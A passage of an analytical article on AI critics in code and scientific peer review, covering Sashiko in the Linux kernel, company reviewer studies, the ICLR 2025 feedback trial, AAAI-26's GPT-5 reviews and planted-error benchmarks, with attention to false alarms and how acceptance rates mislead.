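A coordinating model then merges duplicates and removes nitpicks, speculation and false alarms, reading the source code when it is unsure. One warning doesn't prevent approval, but a critical objection blocks the change unless a person overrides it.

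Cloudflare found it especially useful to tell the critics what to leave out. For example, the security critic is told to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. In the formula, unlikely conditions reduce S, not P. Even if a fault certainly exists, a 1% chance that it will ever cause a 600-minute outage makes the expected saving 6 minutes, barely more than the time needed to check it. Cloudflare's rule makes sense in that case, but it could also suppress a warning about an improbable failure with very serious consequences.

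In its first month, the system produced 159,103 objections in 131,246 reviews, or about 1.2 per review. In Cloudflare's breakdown by critic, 55% were suggestions and 5% were critical. The company says that the security critic had the highest share of critical objections, at 4%, but by its own counts the code-quality critic's share was 8.6%. Programmers used the override on only 0.6% of proposed changes, so the system rarely blocked work that people urgently wanted to release. The override rate is a poor measure of false alarms in general, because programmers can ignore a suggestion without overriding anything.

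According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the company's reviewer labels an objection "Important" if it is a bug that the author should fix before merging, and "Nit" if it is a minor issue. By default, the reviewer leaves out formatting and missing tests, and it never blocks a change. Teams can redefine "Important", limit the number of nitpicks, or require the reviewer to cite a specific line for any claim about how the code behaves.

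A third label, "Pre-existing", marks bugs that were already in the code. OpenAI's published prompt excludes these, and Cloudflare's security critic ignores problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect. Such rules keep a review focused, but they can leave serious faults unreported. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an old bug that the reviewer found next to a change in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. The bug silently wiped a store of encryption keys each time the system synchronised.

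Anthropic's reviewer checks each possible objection against the code's behaviour before posting anything. Suppose the reviewer considers ten unlikely disasters, each with a 10% chance of being real, and a perfect check removes all the false ones. The programmer then reads one objection on average instead of ten, and the formula's average value for each candidate rises from 46 to 59.5 minutes. *CRJudgeBench* suggests that real checks will be far from perfect, since strong models accepted most wrong comments even when they could inspect the code.

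A version that programmers run on their own computers also has an effort setting. At the lower levels, it reports only its highest-confidence objections, so it would tend to leave out an unlikely but disastrous bug, even though raising that bug is worth more than raising a likely but less serious one.

Anthropic says that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, and that the share of pull requests with substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The first figure probably understates false alarms, because it leaves out wrong objections that nobody marks. The reviews cost $15–25 each on average, compared with $1.19 at Cloudflare. OpenAI's formula leaves out the cost of running the critic, but a review is only worthwhile if its objections are together worth more than that cost. On changes of under 50 lines, Anthropic's reviewer raises only half an objection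 on average, although small reviews should also cost less.

Restricting where a critic looks can make it miss real faults. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested Codex Security, a separate OpenAI scanner, under rules that confined it to the latest change and the code directly supporting it. GPT-5.6 reviewing the code directly found 31 vulnerabilities that the scanner missed, and the scanner reported nothing for 21 of them. The scanner found 9 that direct review missed. The rules also banned long tests, so the narrower scope may not explain the whole difference.

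## AI review comments in the Linux kernel and in companies

Programmers can ignore a comment from the Codex reviewer if they disagree with it. In March 2026, a senior Linux kernel developer proposed a stricter rule that would require authors to answer every objection from an AI critic before their changes could be accepted.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, often as a numbered series. Each part of the kernel has maintainers, who review the patches and decide which to accept. The AI critic was Sashiko, which Google engineers had just opened to all the maintainers.

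### How Sashiko reviews a patch

According to Roman Gushchin's launch announcement (2026), Sashiko uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns Sashiko's open-source code. Sashiko's instructions grew out of a set that another kernel developer, Chris Mason, had written for AI review.

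The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's documentation, describes 11 stages:

- **Stages 1–7** each look for a different kind of fault. They cover the purpose of the change, whether the code does what its description claims, the flow of execution, memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware.
- **Stage 8** merges duplicate objections.
- **Stage 9** compares the objections with concerns that earlier stages dismissed, and keeps only those that survive a check against the code.
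- **Stage 10** verifies what is left, filters out false alarms and estimates severity.
- **Stage 11** writes an email with each comment next to the code it concerns.

The severity labels are critical, high, medium and low. In a later email, Gushchin (2026) gave memory corruption and system crashes as examples of problems in the top two levels. A sample result in Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) shows one high-severity issue in a patch and none at the other levels. To produce this result, the model took in about 1.8 million tokens and wrote about 2,500.

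### What the 53% measures

When kernel developers fix a bug, they can add a "Fixes:" line that names the patch which introduced it. Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs identified this way, and it found 53% of them, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and Gushchin notes that many, such as performance problems, are hard or impossible to spot by reading the code.

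The test can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, although the documentation suggests that in some sense it already is. The test contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so they score zero however good they are. It leaves out the bugs that reviewers catch before a patch goes in, and Sashiko might miss many of those.

Some of the patches may not have had much human review either. Mike Rapoport, a memory-management developer, found that 40% of the memory-management patches accepted in one 2025 release had no recorded review or approval, as did 13% in a later release, according to figures quoted by Stoakes (2026). The result still helps in deciding whether to add Sashiko to the existing process, because it measures recall on bugs that the process missed.

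The test does not measure false alarms. Every patch in it has a known bug, and the score depends only on whether Sashiko finds that bug. A critic could score 53% by raising either one objection per patch or ten. At ten per patch, 1,000 patches would produce 10,000 objections, of which only 530 would identify the known bugs. The score would be the same whether the other 9,470 were right or wrong.

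Measuring false alarms requires either patches known to be correct or an expert to judge each objection. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect patches. Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, replied that the kernel might not have any.

The documentation nevertheless puts the rate of false alarms "well within 20% range" and describes most of them as a grey area. It bases this on "limited manual reviews", without giving the number of reviews, how the reviewers classified doubtful cases, or whether the 20% is a share of comments or of whole reviews. Gushchin's announcement described Sashiko as rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes prone to nitpicks and low-value issues, and a maintainer who counts those as false alarms will arrive at a higher figure.

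### Must authors answer every comment?

Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches to accept, announced on 21 March that he would no longer apply a series unless its author had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. He would also wait for a new version if Sashiko had been unable to apply the series to its own copy of the code.

Morton (2026) defended this in an email two days later. Morton argued that the first rule is not to add bugs, and Sashiko finds bugs, so even a 50% hit rate justifies the time people spend checking its output. Morton considers it a good trade if the checking means that the kernel takes in less code with fewer bugs.

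Stoakes objected to the rule but not to the tool. A few days earlier, Stoakes (2026) had estimated that Sashiko's comments on one series were about half noise, while thanking Gushchin for the several real bugs it had found. The objections in Stoakes's reply to Morton (2026) were mainly about what would happen if every comment needed an answer:

- A newcomer might rewrite a series again and again to satisfy objections that the model had made up.
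- Sashiko might contradict a human reviewer.
- A second run often produces new objections, so a series might never be finished.
- Some objections are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter, which adds to the work of people who are already overstretched.

Stoakes had just answered Sashiko's comments on a series of 13 patches, in an email (2026) that shows what the work involves. It goes through seven comments that Stoakes decided not to act on, two of which Stoakes called hallucinations. In one of these, Sashiko proposed putting a warning macro inside an `if` condition, which could not work because the macro returns no value. The other five comments included a possible older bug, a remark about the wording of a comment, and a request to guard against a crash at a point where the kernel would already be unstable. Sashiko had also made a valid comment on the patch that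 the second hallucination was about.

Most of the rejected comments were therefore nitpicks or concerned matters outside the patch series, rather than plainly false. Stoakes still had to read the code to reject them, and wrote that this had taken a lot of time. In OpenAI's formula for the value of an objection, a duty to answer raises the effort of checking every comment, including those an experienced author would otherwise skip.

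Rapoport replied to Morton that if it is worth slowing down for an AI review, it is also worth waiting for a human one, which Morton had not made compulsory. By Stoakes's count, 229 of 1,358 memory-management patches over about six releases were merged without a submaintainer as author or reviewer. Rapoport added that language models can detect possible bugs but not code that will be hard to maintain. Stoakes compared a rule based only on avoiding bugs to a national speed limit of 5 mph, which would save lives but have other effects.

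Gushchin took a position between the two. In an exchange with Stoakes (2026), Gushchin called it unreasonable to make authors address every concern in a language model's review, partly because the output changes from run to run, but reasonable to make them address the critical and high-severity ones. Stoakes had suggested that submaintainers consider only those, and only if checking them didn't take too long.

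That compromise depends on accurate severity labels. One of the seven comments Stoakes rejected was about whether other parts of the code had the same bug the patch was meant to fix. Sashiko had labelled it a high-priority regression, meaning something the patch had made worse, although the patch had not touched that code.

### A hit rate per review and a hit rate per comment

Morton also offered some data. Morton (2026) searched for emails in which Morton had mentioned Sashiko to an author, and counted the replies. In 22 cases, the author agreed that the patches needed changes. In two cases the author said they did not, one reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. (A few more authors said that other code needed changing.)

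Stoakes used the lower number of unanswered emails and calculated that 22 out of 35 reviews, or about 63%, had at least one valid comment. Stoakes put the share of individual comments with some validity lower, at around 50%.

The two rates can be much further apart than that. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews contain one valid comment and the other four contain none. Then 60% of the reviews contain a valid comment, but only 20% of the comments (6 of 30) are valid, and the author has to read and answer all 30.

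More generally, if each comment has a chance q of being valid, independently of the others, a review with n comments has at least one valid comment with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table uses this formula in both directions.

| Comments per review | Rate per comment that gives 63% per review | Rate per review if half the comments are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 75% |
| 3 | 28% | 88% |
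| 5 | 18% | 97% |

A longer review is more likely to contain something useful even if the critic is no more accurate, so a critic can raise its hit rate per review by writing more.

However, the data don't show that Stoakes's 50% was too high, because Stoakes's calculation counts every unanswered email as a failure. Among the 25 emails with a reply, the hit rate was 88%, which is what the formula gives for three comments per review when half of them are valid. Morton's impression of a very high hit rate and Stoakes's impression that half the comments were noise could both have been correct.

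The sample also leaves out any review that Morton didn't mention to the author. If Morton tended to mention the reviews that looked most worrying, the hit rate for all of Sashiko's reviews would be lower than in the sample.

### Bugs the author did not write

A reviewer that reads the surrounding code will sometimes find bugs that were there before the patch. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd (2026), who works on Linux at Microsoft, tested whether such bugs could explain some of the frustration. Exelbierd collected 204 reviews from the memory-management list and extracted 466 objections. A program sorted them by searching for about 50 kinds of phrase, such as "this patch adds" or "not introduced by this patch".

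| What the objection concerns | Share of objections | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted change | 72% | 74 words |
| How the change interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| An older bug | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

Comments about older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average and added about 19 lines. In a few reviews, they made up more than three quarters of the text. Across all reviews they averaged only about 12 words, which understates how much the affected authors had to read.

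Based on the percentages, about 42 objections to older bugs were spread over about 39 reviews, so an affected author typically received one. One objection is quick to read, but the bug it describes can be a lot of work. The author now knows about a fault in somebody else's code and, under Morton's rule, would have had to respond to it.

The true share of older bugs may be higher than 9%, because the program detects one only if the review's wording indicates that the bug is older. Sashiko's question to Stoakes about other code with the same bug, for example, contained no such wording. Exelbierd also looked for objections repeated across reviews and found almost none, which rules out repetition as a major source of annoyance.

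These figures show what the objections were about, not whether they were correct. An objection to the submitted change could still be a false alarm, so the 72% can't settle the disagreement between Morton and Stoakes.

### Kernel practice up to November 2026

In April, Gushchin (2026) described plans to stop including older bugs in Sashiko's reviews of new patches. Sashiko would instead put them in a database for maintainers, merge duplicates and index them by file. Patch authors would no longer have to deal with bugs unrelated to their patches.

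The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, at first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the author and the maintainer. Tso (2026) reported in May that they found the level of false alarms acceptable and would start copying the reviews to their whole mailing list. Tso compared Sashiko to Intel's automated testing service, which kernel developers had long accepted because its reports were useful.

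Park (2026) proposed a written guideline for AI reviews in DAMON, a component that monitors memory use. Park's tool for forwarding Sashiko reviews to a mailing list suggests limiting the number of recipients and starting with a short opinion, for example that Sashiko found an issue and the author will send a new version. This saves each reader from having to work out whether the critique is right.

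Opinions still differed widely. In the May discussion *Stop false review statements*, one developer complained that the amount of noise had changed their view of the tool. Another had seen it find many real bugs, including some in patches that people had already approved. Both could be right about different parts of the kernel, since Gushchin had said at the launch that some had much better instructions than others.

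Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supported using such tools. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (2026) reported in July that he called AI a clearly useful tool and said Linux was not an anti-AI project.

Morton appears to have applied the March rule less strictly by then. When Stoakes submitted a fix for a bug from 2018, Morton (2026) added it to an early collection of patches, noted that human review was pending, and asked whether Sashiko's report on it was a cause for concern. Morton took the patches without waiting for an answer, though one email isn't enough to establish a policy.

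AI tools were finding more bugs than kernel maintainers could comfortably handle. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that security vulnerabilities fixed per release had risen from roughly 500 to more than 1,500. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, described the team as "completely overwhelmed" and estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches in one development cycle were minor fixes or tidying-up prompted by AI tools.

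Many of the reported faults were in old drivers with hardly any users, so an objection could be correct and still have almost no severity. But maintainers felt obliged to investigate, and one developer proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of old networking code. Even a critic that raised no false alarms could have created the same workload.

The networking developers also used more AI models to check AI reviews. In April, their mailing list already had two AI reviewers that shared Mason's instructions, one based on Claude and the other, Sashiko, based on Gemini. By October, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), Kicinski's team was running several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems. This can remove errors that only one model makes, but it can't remove correct objections that aren't worth anyone's time.

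In November, Stoakes gave up several reviewing duties. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* attributes this to the flood of poor AI-written patches, which by then made up about half or more of what Stoakes saw. The complaint was similar to the one in March, that AI can produce work for reviewers much faster than they can deal with it, though Sashiko was not the stated cause.

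A week later, Sashiko's developers argued in its favour that review, not writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so better coding agents alone don't speed up development (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*). On that view, an AI reviewer helps if it saves maintainers more time than they spend on its comments. Neither the 53% nor the 20% measures this net saving.

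### What developers accept elsewhere

Companies have better records of how people respond to AI comments. *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied the use of a tool called RevMate on 587 patches at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the games company Ubisoft. RevMate suggested comments to human reviewers, who decided which ones to pass on to the patch's author.

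| Response to RevMate's comments | Mozilla | Ubisoft |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Not accepted, but marked as a useful tip | 14.6% | 20.5% |
| Accepted, among comments on refactoring | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| Accepted, among comments on how the code functions | 4.8% | 5.2% |

Reviewers accepted RevMate's suggestions for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) more than three times as often as its comments about functional faults. They edited 36 of the 119 comments they accepted. Accepted RevMate comments led to a revision about as often as human comments did (74% against 73%).

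The tool took a median of 43 seconds of a reviewer's time per patch. With about one accepted comment for every five patches, that comes to roughly three and a half minutes per accepted comment. That is little time to spend on a comment about a bug, but many of the accepted comments were about other things.

RevMate's acceptance rates are lower than the 52.7% rate at which Codex comments led to a change inside OpenAI, but the two figures measure different decisions. A RevMate reviewer had to adopt a comment as their own before the author saw it, while Codex comments went straight to the programmer. The models were also from different generations.

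In *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?*, Goldman, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern at Atlassian, which makes project-management software. They used a language model to sort comments into five categories. Developers resolved comments about readability, bugs and maintainability more often than comments about design. So programmers do not always neglect bug reports in favour of style remarks. They may resolve design comments less often because changing a design can mean rewriting the whole patch.

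*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Atlassian's own reviewer, reports that 38.7% of the tool's comments led to code changes. Changes also went through 30.8% faster, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. The drop in human comments is good news only if the tool had already raised the same points, but it could also mean that people were reviewing less carefully.

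*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. How often comments led to changes varied widely between tools. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained a code snippet, came from a tool that reviewed small sections of a change, or came from a manually requested review.

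None of those features measures how serious a fault is. A snippet makes a comment easier to act on, and people who ask for a review are probably more willing to use it. A tool could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making short suggestions with snippets, without finding additional serious faults.

### Acceptance and importance

Whether developers accept an objection depends on whether it is correct, how easy it is to check, how much work the fix takes and how much the fault matters. Acceptance therefore reflects more than importance. A correct warning about a rare locking error may take an expert an afternoon to confirm, but anyone can accept a better variable name in seconds.

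Ranking types of comments by acceptance rate can therefore put less useful ones first. If an accepted refactoring suggestion at Mozilla saved 5 minutes and an accepted functional one saved an hour, then at Mozilla's acceptance rates the average refactoring comment would save 0.9 minutes and the average functional comment 2.9 minutes, before counting the time to read them. These savings are invented, but training a company's critic to maximise acceptance would push it towards refactoring whatever the real savings are.

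Functional comments may have a low acceptance rate because most were false alarms or because many were correct but hard to confirm, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. The critic should raise fewer of them in the first case and supply better evidence, such as a failing test, in the second.

Pressure to accept comments further distorts the acceptance rate. In Morton's 22 successes, authors told the person deciding on their patches that changes were needed. Most were probably right, but some may have found it easier to change the code than to argue. A rule requiring an answer to every comment would strengthen that incentive and raise the acceptance rate without improving the comments.

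Besides wasting time, a persuasive false alarm can also lead developers to add bugs. On the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a critic could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to add twice as many. Another reader thought the worry was overblown because they had never seen Sashiko insist on a fix for a nonexistent bug. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, described a milder case in which Sashiko correctly identified a fault but misled the developer by proposing confusing solutions.

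AI review could make more patches worse than better even if its false alarms led authors to break only a small share of sound patches. Suppose 10% of patches contain a bug, Sashiko finds 53% of those bugs, and authors fix every one it finds. Out of 1,000 patches, 53 get better. If false alarms led authors to break 6% of the 900 sound patches, 54 would get worse. All 107 changes would count as successes in an acceptance rate. Nobody has measured the real break rate, and later human review and testing would catch some of the damage.

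Researchers could use the kernel's records to find some of the important objections that authors wrongly rejected or ignored. They would check which of the dismissed comments describe a bug that a later "Fixes:" patch repaired. This method would miss bugs that nobody has found yet.

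## AI feedback in scientific peer review: ICLR 2025 and AAAI-26

When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, a few other people in the field review it, listing its strengths and weaknesses and usually giving it a score. The authors can often respond in a rebuttal before editors, or senior reviewers at a conference, decide whether to accept the paper. A wrong result in a paper may stay undiscovered, whereas a missed kernel bug is often found when something crashes. Good reviewers can also disagree about whether a real weakness matters.

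Two large AI conferences have tried using models in peer review, in different ways. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had a model criticise human reviews for its 2025 meeting. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had a model review every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, AAAI-26.

### Criticising the reviewers at ICLR

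Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe an agent that looked for three kinds of fault in a review:

- Vague criticism, such as "not novel" with no mention of similar work. The agent asked the reviewer to be specific.
- Misunderstandings, such as a request for something already in the paper. The agent quoted the passage and asked whether it answered the question.
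- Unprofessional remarks, such as insults aimed at the authors. The agent suggested rephrasing them.

Like the second critic in DeepSeekMath-V2, the agent criticised critiques. It was not meant to add objections to the paper. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The agent combined five instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two read the paper and the review and proposed comments, and a third merged their lists. A fourth, the critic, corrected or deleted false comments, checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the paper, and removed nitpicks. The fifth put the comments into a standard format.

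Feedback then had to pass four automated tests, also run by language models, before the system sent it:

1. It suggests a change and doesn't just praise the reviewer.
2. It speaks to the reviewer, not to the paper's authors.
3. It adds something to what the reviewer already wrote.
4. It has the right format.

If the feedback failed, the system started again from the beginning. After a second failure it sent nothing.

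None of these tests checks whether a comment is true, so accuracy depended on the earlier steps. The instructions allowed the agent to point out a reviewer's misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper, so it rarely did, and most of its comments were about vagueness. This kept false alarms down but probably prevented some of the most valuable corrections, since a reviewer who marks a paper down for lacking an experiment it contains does more harm than one who is merely vague.

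### How many reviewers received feedback

The organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews for feedback in one group, half in another and all in the third. Published totals for the trial differ because they count different things:

| Reviews | Number |
|---|---|
| All reviews | 44,831 |
| Not selected (control group) | 22,364 |
| Selected for feedback | 22,467 |
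| – received feedback | 18,946 |
| – needed none, according to the agent | 2,692 |
| – feedback failed the tests | 829 |

The figure of "more than 20,000" reviews in the paper's abstract fits the number selected for feedback, not the number that received it. The paper's 42.3% is the share of all reviews that received feedback. Among the selected reviews, the share was 84.3%.

Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because it leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none. But even if none of those reviewers revised, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, still well above the control group's, so the feedback prompted many revisions.

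The reviewers who revised their reviews had received 18,322 suggestions and adopted about 12,222 of them, or two thirds. That is 17.5% of all 69,836 suggestions sent. The count of adopted suggestions comes from Claude, whose labels matched human labels on 92% of a test sample. Each review cost about 50 cents to process, so each adopted suggestion cost roughly 90 cents.

Reviewers who adopt a suggestion don't always improve their reviews. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The agent had caught a question already answered in the paper, but the authors still faced a request for more work. Another reviewer pasted the agent's two example questions into the review word for word.

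### What the trial can and can't show

The first four rows of this table compare randomly assigned groups, so the feedback is the likely cause of any reliable difference. The last row compares reviewers who chose to revise with those who chose not to.

| Result | Selected for feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 21 | 7 |
| Length of authors' rebuttal, in words | 855 | 807 |
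| Length of reviewer's reply, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |
| | **Revised** | **Did not revise** |
| Words added to the review | 80 | 2 |

Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to revise, and they may already have been more conscientious. The 80-word figure therefore describes what keen reviewers did after receiving feedback, while the extra 14 words in the first row are the average effect of being selected for feedback.

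Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of greater engagement, which is plausible because a specific objection is easier to answer than a vague one. But longer rebuttals are also more work for authors, and word counts don't measure the quality of the discussion.

The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. With about 11,500 papers, the result is compatible with no effect or a rise of up to around three percentage points. The agent wasn't meant to argue for or against papers, so finding no effect would not mean it had failed. The trial didn't test whether decisions became more accurate.

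The most quoted evidence that the feedback improved reviews is a blind comparison in which two AI researchers preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. Zou and Thakkar's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* presents this as the feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. However, the sample included only reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Nearly three quarters of the reviewers who got feedback didn't revise at all.

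The judges may also have favoured longer text. Slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe a randomised experiment in which researchers padded reviews with useless material, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. The average rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used GPT-5 to review 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated the computing credits. Each AI review was clearly labelled, appeared beside at least two human reviews, and gave no score or recommendation.

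The system worked in stages:

1. It converted each PDF into text that preserved the layout of tables and the notation of equations. In early tests, GPT-5 had misread both when it had only the PDF.
2. It examined the paper five times, for its story (the problem, the main claim and whether the evidence supports it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. GPT-5 could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related work when judging significance.
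3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It compared the draft with the paper, looking for unsupported claims and factual errors.
5. It revised the draft.

A smaller model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language, and people inspected the ones it flagged. Invented references are a common fault in AI writing, but in a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 references, the team found only one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

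Authors and reviewers could rate individual reviews in a survey, which drew 5,834 responses: 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and the three criteria on which human reviews did better.

| Criterion | Better reviews | Difference in average rating |
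|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the reader hadn't considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

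Respondents reported that the AI reviews found more technical errors than human reviews did but also made more of their own, which is the usual trade-off between recall and precision.

Some biases in the survey probably favoured the AI. People chose whether to respond, and authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. The NeurIPS slides report that authors rate positive reviews more highly, and the AI reviews could not recommend rejection. The AI reviews' advantage in thoroughness may come partly from their length, which respondents also complained about.

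Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But only 13.8% of the human reviewers said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

### Which weakness sinks the paper?

The survey also collected 320 usable written comments. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, and factual errors, including misread tables and equations. One author praised a review's thoroughness but said that it "leaned toward exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

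Misreadings are the easiest of these problems to deal with, because the authors can point to the right number in the table. A nitpick is harder to answer because it is true. The authors can only argue that it doesn't matter, and a busy decision-maker may still count it against them.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes translation software 2 points more accurate in any language. In this invented example, a critic raises four objections, all true:

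| Objection | Does it sink the paper? |
|---|---|
| An equation contains the wrong symbol | Not if the software uses the right formula |
| The result comes from a single training run | Yes, if scores usually vary by 3 points between runs, but not if they vary by 0.1 |
| All the tests used European languages | It sinks the claim about any language, but the authors could make a narrower claim |
| Another team published the same method last year | The result may still be right, but there may be little reason to publish it |

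A critic could find all four by working through a list of common weaknesses. To rank them, it has to know how much such scores usually vary, how much the paper's main claim depends on each result, what other researchers have already published, and the conference's priorities. The passage with the fault contains little of that information.

Adding up the objections doesn't help either, because a sound paper with 12 small weaknesses would look worse than a paper with one weakness that makes its main result meaningless. OpenAI's formula for code review is also hard to apply to papers. An engineer can at least guess how many hours a bug would waste, but there is no comparable unit for the harm of publishing an unoriginal paper.

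The AAAI system also had little chance to judge importance well. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* leaves subjective judgements to people. When GPT-5 searched for related work, it was instructed to ignore preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. AI research moves so fast that the closest earlier work is often a preprint, so this rule could make an unoriginal paper look new.

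### Weaknesses that disappeared from the final review

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A model altered the papers to plant 783 weaknesses, one at a time, and another model judged whether each review mentioned the planted weakness. The table compares a review written from a single prompt, the stage for that type of weakness, and the final review.

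| Type of weakness | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The staged system found about 50% more weaknesses than the single prompt. For most types of weakness, the final review did better than the stage dedicated to that type because it could also use the other stages' findings.

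The system did worse on significance. The stage dedicated to it identified 82 of 154 planted weaknesses, but only 69 appeared in the final review, so at least 13 were lost after GPT-5 had found them. GPT-5 may have ranked them below other objections, or removed them during self-critique because they were hard to support. Respondents also thought the system handled this kind of objection badly.

The benchmark can't show whether the system put its objections in a sensible order. A review gets full credit for mentioning the planted weakness anywhere, even at the end of a long list of nitpicks, and loses nothing for false alarms. Many of the planted weaknesses, such as those in presentation, wouldn't justify rejecting a paper.

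### Planting fatal errors

Human reviewers are a weak standard for comparison. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with the organisers of a leading AI conference to put three versions of a paper through its review process, each with one major error in a central claim. Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reports that of 79 reviewers, 54 said nothing about the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound and one found it "fishy". Even if the five reviewers missing from these counts had all questioned the error, only six of 79 would have done so.

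According to the NeurIPS slides, GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when steered towards it, and never found the third. All three came from versions of one paper, so the comparison may not hold for other papers.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They used models to plant errors in papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), producing 713 altered papers. Each error had to invalidate a key claim, which excluded lesser weaknesses such as an irrelevant citation or a missing experiment that wouldn't change the conclusion. The critics had to rank passages by how likely they were to contain a major error.

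| Critic | Error in first three passages | Error in first ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

This test measures ranking as well as detection. GPT-5 found the most errors, but only about half of those it found were among its first three passages. If its ten passages had been in random order, 30% would have been there. Its ranking was therefore better than chance, but a reviewer who checked only the first three passages would have missed more than four fifths of the fatal errors. GPT-5 may sometimes have ranked a real error above the planted one, which would make the score too low.

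Newer critics find many more planted errors, though no later study has repeated this test with them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, with structured instructions, found 75.6% of planted mathematical errors in astrophysics papers and 91.1% in machine-learning papers. Two open-weight models designed for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3% of planted errors across all types, so specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee that a critic can detect errors.

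Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because there is no text to check, so the critic has to know what should have been there.

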